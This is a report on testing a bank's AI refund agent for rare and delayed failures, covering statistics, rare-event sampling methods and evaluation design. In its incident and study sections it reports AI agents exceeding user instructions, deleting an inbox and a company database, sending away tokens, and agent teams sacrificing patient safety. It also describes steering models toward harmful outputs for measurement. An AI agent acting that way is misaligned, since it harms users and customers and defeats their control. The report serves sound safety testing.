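A bank's agent may soon serve many customers who use their own AI agents to communicate with it. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported in October that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) reported that most of these customers had granted access and supplied their login details, but that some agents appeared to go beyond what their users had asked.

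A customer with an invalid claim might give up after two tries, but the customer's AI agent could reword the claim 50 times in an hour. If the bank's agent wrongly approves 2% of such attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A test in which the simulated customer ends the chat after the first refusal would miss this risk.

The bank may also split the work among several agents of its own. One could confirm the customer's identity, one read the policy, one make the payment and one write the message. Each might pass its own test even though none checks that both hotel charges have settled.

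*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams across five Claude models. In two software projects, the researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

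The teams sacrificed patients' safety more often than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

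A better model did not reliably close the gap. In the second project, a system for recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A bank therefore can't use a team's results on one workflow to predict that team's results on another.

Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a lead agent responsible for its safety and able to change any part of it. In a refund team, the equivalent would be one agent that checks the whole case before the payment and can stop the payment.

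These experiments used only Claude models and involved no payments, and the researchers deliberately made the goals conflict, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about refunds. But a bank can easily repeat the comparison by running its test cases once with a single agent and once with the team, then comparing the final ledgers.

### Losses that surface weeks later

A customer may not notice a missing refund until the next card statement, and may then wait weeks to complain. This delay is a particular problem for a staged rollout. Suppose the bank starts the agent on 1% of cases and doubles its share every two weeks. If complaints take six weeks to arrive, the agent will be about to take on 8% of cases when the first one comes in. By then the agent will have handled about 3,200 cases, and the bank will have decided three times to expand based on a period when hardly anyone could have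 complained.

The bank's own reconciliation may be faster, but it finds only errors that make its records disagree, such as a ledger entry of £180 for a payment of £108. If the agent refuses a valid claim, reconciliation misses the error because the ledger and the payment system both show no payment.

Some late disputes may not involve an error by any system. In The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, Monica Eaton of Chargebacks911 predicts a new type of chargeback, a card payment reversed after a customer disputes it. In these cases, a customer's shopping agent follows its instructions, but the customer doesn't want what it bought. Chargebacks911 sells help with disputes, so it has a reason to expect more of them. Even so, a refund agent's test cases should include a few disputes of this type, because they are neither fraud nor a merchant's mistake.

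### Why the bank cannot stage these failures with real customers

Some technology companies test for rare conditions by creating them in the live system, for example by switching off their own servers to see what breaks. With payments, the damage may be permanent, so Davidovic and Tourpe argue that controls have to act before the money moves.

Other firms would also be affected. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order software for 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading in 75 stocks during that time and helped move their prices by more than 5%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result. If a bank deliberately overloaded a shared payment system as a test, it could delay payments between firms that had never agreed to take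 part in the test.

The bank also cannot ethically refuse valid claims just to see how long people take to complain. It can try to copy its live systems instead, but an accurate copy of last December would need the account history of everyone who used the bank that month. UK data protection law requires firms to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Masking that data can break the links between records that caused the original problem.

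The bank can still reproduce part of each failure:

| Failure | A partial substitute |
|---|---|
| Errors that build up | Run the agent through twelve consecutive months without correcting its books, then compare them with an accountant's |
| A misread policy | After each policy change, have staff check the first 50 decisions that depend on it |
| Month-end or an outage | Replay the busiest day of last year at full speed, with one system down |
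| A shared weakness | Let testers share tricks that work, and measure the total paid over a weekend |
| Agents that react to one another | Connect the bank's other automated systems and several customers' agents to the test |
| Late losses | Check every canary case by hand, or delay expansion until most complaints would have arrived |

The twelve-month run is probably the most useful for the effort it takes, because a year can be simulated in hours. The test with several agents is harder to make realistic, since the bank has to guess how other people's agents will behave.

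### Public cases are a selected sample

The four cases below became public because Knight broke a securities rule, an Air Canada customer took a small claim to a tribunal, and the two agents belonged to people with an audience online. A bank that notices 50 wrong refunds and corrects them has little reason to tell anyone. Firms also generally don't publish how many cases their agents handle without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from public incidents.

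The right test is also much easier to identify after a failure than before it, because a tester who had never heard of these cases would have had thousands of other things to try.

### A crypto agent gives away its tokens, February 2026

Lobstar Wilde was a hobby project by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. For weeks the agent had no access to money. Pash then gave it a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and freedom to trade, with no period on a small budget in between. The builder's own account, by pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, explains what happened:

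1. A stranger created a crypto token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, or about 52 million tokens.
2. The agent saw this balance during a conversation but never saved it to a file.
3. The name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's supplier rejected every further request. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but this crash came first.
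4. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old messages. From these it picked up its habit of giving tokens to people who begged for money online, but not its earlier balance.
5. Someone asked for about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, took all 52 million tokens to be the new purchase, and sent them all.

The tokens were worth $441,000, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The loss was partly on paper, because the agent had received the tokens for free and probably could not have sold so many at that price.

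A tester could have caught the fault by restarting the agent halfway through a task, with tokens already in the wallet, and checking that it sent only what it had just bought. A $500 limit in the wallet software would have prevented the loss even without that test. A refund agent needs the same test, because it could mistake an old credit on a customer's account for the refund it was about to make.

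### An instruction lost in a full inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, set up an email agent with OpenClaw, the same software that Lobstar Wilde used. She told it to confirm before acting and tested it on a dummy inbox. It then began deleting emails from her real inbox, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) by ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, the real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction.

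The only harm ICAEW reports is the deleted email. Yue tested the right task, but with too little data. A test inbox as large as the real one, filled with copies of old messages, would probably have exposed the problem. The equivalent for a bank is to give some test customers ten years of transactions and hundreds of earlier messages.

ICAEW describes another incident in which written instructions failed. A coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the software did not block the deletion.

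### Air Canada's invented refund rule, 2024

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such rule and refused the claim. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable.

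The award was only about C$800. The larger risk was that the chatbot might have given the same answer to every bereaved customer who asked, though there is no public evidence that it did. How Air Canada tested the chatbot is not publicly known, and the chatbot was much simpler than a modern agent.

A suitable test would have been to ask about every refund policy in ways that invite a wrong answer, such as "Can I claim this after I've flown?", and compare each reply with the written rule. Checking the ledger would have missed the error because the chatbot moved no money, but the tribunal still made the airline pay for what the chatbot had promised.

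### Knight Capital loses $460 million, 2012

Knight's automated system had no language model, but the SEC's order describes in unusual detail how a tested system failed in live use. Knight installed code for a new stock exchange programme in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

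The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that stopped this code from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the code. The new programme reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

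Several safeguards failed. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to anything that could stop new orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on the old code there too and made the losses worse.

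Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Rehearsing the rollback with one server deliberately left out of date might also have shown that removing the new code was dangerous. The equivalent for an AI agent is to restore the old version in a test system while some servers still run the new one.

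Knight had already had a warning in October 2011. It ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

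## How can the rate of a rare failure be estimated before launch?

A bank can estimate the rate of a common failure by counting. If the refund agent mishandles 30 of 600 test cases, its failure rate is near 5%. Counting doesn't work when a failure is too rare to appear in the test. The bank can then calculate how high the rate could still be, or use methods that get more information from each run.

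### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance that it handles one case without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n tests would happen only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
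3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3.
4. Therefore p ≈ 3/n.

At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would be even less likely. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/n.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
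| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A bank that sees one failure therefore needs about 474,000 tests, instead of 300,000, to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the true rate could lie anywhere below it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training to write more secure code. In 2,000 runs, neither version typically made the targeted mistake, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand runs.

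### When 3,000 tests count for fewer

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the cases resemble real traffic. Test plans often break both assumptions.

Suppose the bank reaches 3,000 tests by running 600 cases five times each. If the agent always fails on some cases and never on others, the repeats add no information. The bank then has only 600 independent tests, and the limit is 500 failures a month instead of 100. If failures are equally likely on every case, the limit of 100 is right. The correct limit is usually somewhere between the two, so 3,000 different cases are better for estimating this rate than 600 repeated ones. Cases that share a cause of failure, such as one ambiguous sentence in the refund policy, raise the limit further.

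A test that over-samples rare types of case needs a separate upper limit on the failure rate for each type. If 150 tests of one type produce no failures, the limit for that type is 2%. The imaginary bank handles 500 refunds to new accounts a month, so a 2% limit allows at most 10 failures. It handles 70,000 duplicate charges a month, so the same limit allows up to 1,400. A small test is therefore much more useful for rare types of case than for common ones.

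Testing again after every failure also weakens the bound. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If engineers make ten changes that don't affect the failure rate, and rerun the test on fresh cases after each one, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The bank should count every attempt, or keep a final set of cases that it uses only once.

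### From a rate to a loss

A bank can make a failure rate useful for a launch decision by converting it into an expected loss, which is the number of failures multiplied by their average cost. If the payment system limits the loss from any one failure to £500, then 3,000 clean tests put the expected loss at no more than 100 failures at £500 each, or £50,000 a month. With a limit of £50, the maximum falls to £5,000. Cutting the limit to a tenth reduces this figure as much as running ten times as many clean tests, and is far cheaper.

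Expected loss can hide a disaster, though. Compare two faults:

- **Fault A** causes about 100 double refunds of £180 every month, at a cost of £18,000.
- **Fault B** costs nothing in 99 months out of 100. In the other month, the agent misreads a rule and wrongly pays 10,000 people £180 each, or £1.8 million.

Faults A and B both have an expected loss of £18,000 a month. To tell them apart, the bank can calculate the average loss in the worst 1% of months, which risk managers call expected shortfall. This is £1.8 million for fault B. For fault A it is about £23,000, which is above £18,000 because the number of double refunds varies a little by chance.

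Fault B is also much harder to rule out by testing, because the bank has to count months instead of cases. After 12 clean months, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a disastrous month is still 22%. An hourly cap on refunds might not catch the fault either, since the loss is only £2,500 an hour.

### Can testing ever show very high reliability?

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft control software long before language models existed. A common target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets this target. By the 3/n rule, the test would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which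 several teams separately write versions of the same program and engineers multiply the versions' failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a tester has no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely, then after n tests without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failures is only about one half. After 3,000 such tests, the refund agent would have roughly even odds of handling another 3,000 cases without a failure, and it handles that many in less than a day.

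The simplest reply is that a refund agent does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testing can support more modest claims, and a large bank could run enough tests to support a limit of one failure in 100,000. The 300,000 runs needed might take days if done in parallel, and would cost £60,000 at an assumed 20p each. Finding 300,000 different and realistic cases would be harder, because that is as many as the bank receives in three months.

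Another reply is that the tester has some knowledge beforehand. This reply is weak for a language model, since nobody can inspect one and conclude that it has no faults, but stronger for a short program that checks each payment. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems with two protections, one complex and one simple enough that it might have no faults. They showed that the failure rate of the complex part, multiplied by the probability that the simple part has any fault, gives an upper limit on how often both fail together. Suppose the agent orders a second refund in 1 case in 1,000, and the bank's engineers are 99% sure that the program blocking duplicates has no faults. The chance of a double payment is then at most 1 in 100,000 per case. The 99% is still a judgement, and the calculation covers only the failures that the program checks for.

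Neither reply helps with rare mistakes that no simple program can recognise, such as a wrong but plausible refusal. Researchers have tried to address these by getting more information from each test than a pass or a fail.

### Forecasting the worst cases from milder ones

A single run does not show how likely an agent was to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models gave only their most likely answer, Phi-4 complied with 1.0% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 1.6%. When each model answered every request 10,000 times, Phi-4 complied at least once with 27.1% of them and Llama 3.1 8B with 74.0%. Most of these requests had a failure probability so small that one run would almost never reveal it.

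Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen at a larger scale. Applied to the refund agent, their method works like this:

1. **Measure.** Take a random sample of cases, say 1,000, and run each one many times to estimate its failure probability, p.
2. **Transform.** Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher p gives a higher score. The conversion spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.
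3. **Rank.** Sort the cases by score. The highest of 1,000 cases has a tail share of 1/1,000, the second highest 2/1,000, and so on.
4. **Fit.** For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the tail share: ln(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. **Extrapolate.** Extend the line to the share of interest, such as the worst case in 100,000.

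The last step follows from the fitted line. The worst case in n has a tail share of 1/n, so:

- ln(1/n) = aψ + b
- −ln n = aψ + b
- ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Undoing the transformation gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the worst case in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 0.3%. A line through these two points has a = −13.29 and b = −30.30, though a real forecast would use ten points. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51, so ψ = −(11.51 − 30.30)/(−13.29), or about −1.41. The forecast failure rate p for the worst case in 100,000 is therefore about 1.6%.

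| Case | Failure probability, p | −ln p | Score, ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% (measured) | 5.81 | −1.76 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.76% (forecast) | 4.89 | −1.59 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1.6% (forecast) | 4.11 | −1.41 |

The score rises by 0.17 each time the cases become ten times rarer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect this straight-line relationship. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the tail share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose this pattern partly by analogy with other trends in language models, so the main evidence for it is that it often fits.

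A forecast of total failures must include ordinary cases as well as the worst ones. On the line above, the worst 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 monthly cases would produce about two failures. The other 99,000 each fail less than 0.1% of the time, but together they could add up to 99 more. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the total separately, by combining measured probabilities for ordinary cases with forecast probabilities for the worst. They found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

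### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. Larger samples improved the forecasts.

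Those tests mostly predicted the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could read directly from the model. A bank would instead have to run each case repeatedly and check the results. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 to 500 answers per query, and their predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But they left out topics where any of the first 100 queries failed more than half the time, and most of the failure probabilities they needed were large enough to measure with a few hundred runs.

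For the refund agent, measuring a probability near 0.1% takes several thousand runs of the same case, or several million runs for 1,000 cases. That is more than the 300,000 clean tests the method would replace, but the bank can repeat 1,000 cases much more easily than it can collect 300,000 new ones. The bank can also stop early on cases that are clearly not among the worst ten.

Too few repeats would bias the forecast, because choosing the ten highest scores favors cases that failed unusually often by chance. If each case is run 1,000 times, one that truly fails 0.1% of the time has an 8% chance of failing three or more times, which would make it look at least three times as risky as it is.

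The method also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones, which would be false if fraudsters learn from each other. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts hold when the queries change, or at more than 1,000 times the original sample size.

### Making rare failures common

Two older techniques, importance sampling and splitting, reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability.

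Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice only if it makes two mistakes in a row. First it skips the check on whether the original payment went through, which happens in 1 in 100 cases. Then it sends a new payment order with a new reference number, which happens in 1 in 100 of those cases. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no failures.

**Importance sampling** makes the agent fail more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. For example, an agent might make a double payment only when it makes two independent mistakes, each of which normally occurs in 1% of runs. The tester alters the agent to make each mistake in half of runs, so about 250 of 1,000 runs end in a double payment. Each mistake is now 50 times more likely than normal, so each double payment counts as 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.0004, of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 250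 × 0.0004 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a margin of error of about 11% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 3.3 million runs to be as precise.

**Splitting** leaves the agent unchanged and concentrates testing on runs that have started to go wrong. The tester runs 1,000 cases as far as the first decision, and in about 10 of them the agent skips the check. The tester saves those 10 runs at that point and continues 100 copies of each. About 10 of the 1,000 copies end in a double payment. The estimate is 10/1,000 × 10/1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. It is less precise than the first estimate, but ordinary testing would still need about 50,000 complete runs to match its precision.

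Both techniques can give a wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose half of all double payments have a different cause, such as the agent confusing two currencies, and the altered agent almost never makes that mistake. Importance sampling would then give about half the true rate, with the same small margin of error. Splitting can also underestimate the rate if the tester copies only the runs that skipped the check and discards the others.

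### What the 2026 studies found

The difficulty in applying importance sampling to a language model is building an altered model that fails often but in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which pushes it towards harmful answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a modified copy of the model, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model's word choices.

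Two other groups use splitting. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of half-written answers at intervals, copy those that seem more likely to lead to the rare result and drop some of the rest, tracking how much probability each one represents. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the model's internal activity instead of its text. They raise a threshold step by step towards the rare result and multiply together the shares that pass each step.

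| Study | What it estimates | Models | Saving over ordinary sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to a given request | Five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 | 10–20 times fewer samples | Close to counts from 10,000 samples for most requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen words appearing in a short text | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Over 800 times less computing for very rare single words on GPT-2 | With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15 |
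| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | Qwen3-8B | About 1,000 checked runs in place of up to hundreds of thousands | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories, harmful answers | TinyStories-33M, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | About 2 times at best in a detailed story test | Averages close to the true rate, but single estimates varied widely |
| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen word becoming the model's top choice | Models with 1, 2 and 4 layers | No single figure; the reference counts took about 4 billion samples | Less biased than the best earlier method, but more scattered |

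The method saved the most computation on the most artificial events, which were single words. Yang and colleagues chose these because they could calculate the true probabilities separately, even those as low as one in a billion. When the text had to contain three chosen words, the method reduced computation by a factor of at most 35 if the order was fixed and 11 if it was not. For the most common three-word events, training the modified copy took more computation than it saved. A double refund is more like the three-word events, because several things have to go wrong.

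The efficiency of splitting depends on identifying early which runs are likely to fail. In the story test by Liu and colleagues, the best predictor used the model's internal activity early in the text and a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score from the start made splitting less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will develop.

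Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling can greatly underestimate failure rates. It worked well on short test expressions, which could fail in only one way. Whole functions could fail in several ways, and for one of them the altered model produced none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote, and two importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low. The researchers' preferred method uses the altered model's observed failures to measure how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration gets weaker, then extends that trend to the real model. Its estimate for the same function was within a factor of about 1.3, but it was eight times too low on another function, and five times too high on the first function when the researchers tested an earlier version of the model. They could tell which failures the altered model had missed only because they had already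 counted the real model's failures, which a bank would not have done.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of method. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's probability of complying from about 1 in a million to 19%. A bank that measures the failure rate for one customer's wording of a claim learns little about the rate when another customer words it differently, so it needs to sample many wordings.

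The best method depends on how harmful underestimates are compared with overestimates. An estimate that is too low could lead a bank to launch a dangerous agent, while one that is too high might only delay a safe one. Parulekar and Liu scored the same estimates under different penalties. Their own method generally did best when errors in both directions counted about equally. An older method, which tends to overestimate, did best when underestimates counted for much more.

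### From short texts to agents

These five studies measured single answers, short stories, code completions or individual words, mostly from small models. None tested an agent that uses tools to complete a long task. Several obstacles make it hard to apply their results to the refund agent.

Steering and retraining need the model's weights, and reweighting needs the exact probability of every word the model writes. A bank that rents a model from a supplier usually has access to neither. Splitting is easier to adapt to a rented model because the bank can save and copy a run without seeing inside the model. But the bank has to copy everything that affects the outcome, including the test ledger, the queue of payment orders and the simulated customer.

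Importance sampling can become less reliable as conversations get longer, because it multiplies together a correction for each word. If an altered model makes each of 1,000 words 1% less likely, the combined correction is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. One such run could outweigh all the others in the estimate. The longest texts in the study by Yang and colleagues had 50 tokens, while a refund conversation with its tool calls can easily have thousands.

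Angell and colleagues give a formula, which they have not tested, for conversations in which a second model plays the customer. It corrects only for the agent's words, because the simulated customer would respond to the same words in the same way whichever version of the agent said them. Even if the formula works, it would estimate the failure rate with simulated customers, who are often easier to serve than real ones.

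A model judge that is accurate enough for ordinary tests can be useless for rare failures. If it wrongly flags 1 correct case in 1,000 and the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, testing the agent 100,000 times will produce about 100 false alarms and one real failure. A program that checks the ledger is much safer here, and people should read every failure it reports.

The agent's failure rate may depend on the state of the customer's account or on mistakes the agent made last month. A rate measured on fresh accounts does not cover those conditions. The measured rate also applies only to the version tested, since a new model or prompt can change how often the agent fails.

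The bank can still use the basic idea of splitting without special access. Many serious failures require an outside event, such as a timeout, and then a mistake by the agent. The bank can take the rate of timeouts from its payment records and use fault injection to measure how often the agent then pays twice. Suppose timeouts occur in 1 of every 2,000 refund cases, and the agent pays twice in 20 of 1,000 tests with a deliberate timeout. The estimated rate of double payment is 1/2,000 × 2%, or 1 in 100,000 refund cases.

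If none of the 1,000 tests had ended in a double payment, the upper limit on double payments would be 0.3% of timeouts, or about one every seven months. Showing this with ordinary cases would take about two million tests without a double payment. For a bank that rents its model, testing the risky condition directly is probably the most useful way to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

The accuracy of an estimate based on injected faults depends on how closely those faults match real ones. In Li's experiments, strong models repeated an action about a hundred times as often when the original request was still in progress as when only the reply was lost, so a bank that tested only lost replies could badly underestimate its risk. The rate of faults and the rate at which the agent mishandles them may also rise together at month-end. If so, the bank should measure both under those conditions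 instead of multiplying two yearly averages.

### Failures nobody has specified

Every method here starts with a rule for deciding whether a run has failed. Yang and colleagues use a function that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the 3/n bound also depends on counting failures with such a rule. If nobody thought to check whether the agent reveals one customer's address to another, 300,000 tests recorded as clean may include hundreds of leaks.

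A broad rule for what counts as a failure reduces this problem. If the bank counts any difference between the final ledger and the correct one, it will catch wrong payments whose cause nobody predicted. It will miss harm that leaves the ledger correct, such as a false promise or a leaked address. A broad rule is not enough for importance sampling, because the tester also has to decide which kinds of failure to make more common.

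Saved test runs can help estimate the rate of a failure that someone thinks of later. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after collecting their samples. Under the widest definition, the best splitting estimates were still within about 2% of the reference rate, while estimates from two methods that had steered the model towards stories meeting the original definition were about 60% too low. A bank should therefore keep full records of its ordinary test runs, so that it can grade them again under a new definition of failure.

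The bank can also estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose staff read 3,000 independent runs, sort every failure by type, and find six types that occurred exactly once. The chance is then about 6/3,000, or 1 in 500. At 100,000 cases a month, new types would keep appearing well after launch. The estimate covers only failures that staff would recognise, and it does not include what the new ones would cost.

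## Do offline results predict what happens with real customers?

Benchmarks, simulation, replay and shadow mode are offline tests, meaning no customer receives the agent's reply. In an online test, such as a canary release, some customers do. Offline tests are cheaper and safer, so a bank would like to base most decisions on them. Studies from Nubank, Meituan and Meta suggest that offline results can help a firm choose which version of an agent to try next, but are a poor substitute for a live trial.

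### Where a recorded conversation stops being useful

Replay stops matching real life once the agent asks for something the clerk did not, such as the hotel guest's receipt. The tester can then give the agent the guest's recorded reply, which doesn't answer the agent's question, or have a language model write a new one, which makes the rest of the test a simulation. If the agent's reply differs from the clerk's in some important way on one turn in five, only 0.8^6, or 26%, of six-turn conversations will still match the record at the end. Those will mostly be the easy ones, so a bank that graded only complete replays would overrate its agent.

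A tester can avoid the problem by grading one decision at a time. The agent sees the conversation up to just before one of the clerk's messages, and the tester grades only what the agent does next. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cut to prepare failed conversations for training. It drops everything after the first wrong decision, because an agent that had decided correctly would never have reached the later turns.

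Grading single decisions has its own weakness, because the clerk has already done part of the work. If the clerk has confirmed the guest's identity and found both charges before the agent joins, the agent only has to make the payment. With a real customer, the agent would also have to do those earlier steps itself.

### What shadow mode adds

Shadow mode shows whether the agent can handle current cases, policies and live systems, but not how customers would respond to it, because a clerk still talks to them. It can also make the agent look better than it is. If the clerk asks the customer for a receipt, the agent can use it even if it would not have asked for one itself. The bank can reduce this effect by recording the agent's proposed next step before the clerk sends each message.

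Cases where the agent and the clerk disagree are the most useful. Suppose they reach different decisions in 80 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers who don't know which decision came from the agent find that the clerk was right in 50 and the agent in 30. The agent's error rate is then at least 5%, and the clerk's at least 3%. Both rates could be higher, because an outdated policy may have misled both in some of the other 920 cases. The reviewers should check a sample of those too.

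### Checking the model judge

A bank that uses a model judge to grade messages should first compare the judge's verdicts with those of its own experts.

The share of cases on which they agree can mislead. Suppose the experts fail 10 conversations out of 100 and the judge passes all of them. They agree on 90%, yet the judge has found nothing. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

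κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a conversation. In the example, p_e is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0. If the judge instead fails 10 conversations, 8 of which the experts also failed, p_o is 0.96, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

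The bank can also correct the judge's count of failures. Suppose the comparison shows that the judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it flags 8% of live conversations, the true failure rate r satisfies 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.08, so r is 4%, half the flagged rate.

This correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. A new version of the agent may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting, so experts need to label some of the new version's conversations as well. The judge should also not be told which version it is grading. Jiang and colleagues withhold this information from their judge, along with any earlier quality scores.

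Even a good judge misses many failures at high volume. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge with a 95% catch rate still passes one in twenty unsupported answers. If the imaginary bank's agent sent 2,000 wrong messages a month, that judge would miss 100 of them.

### Nubank's five agents

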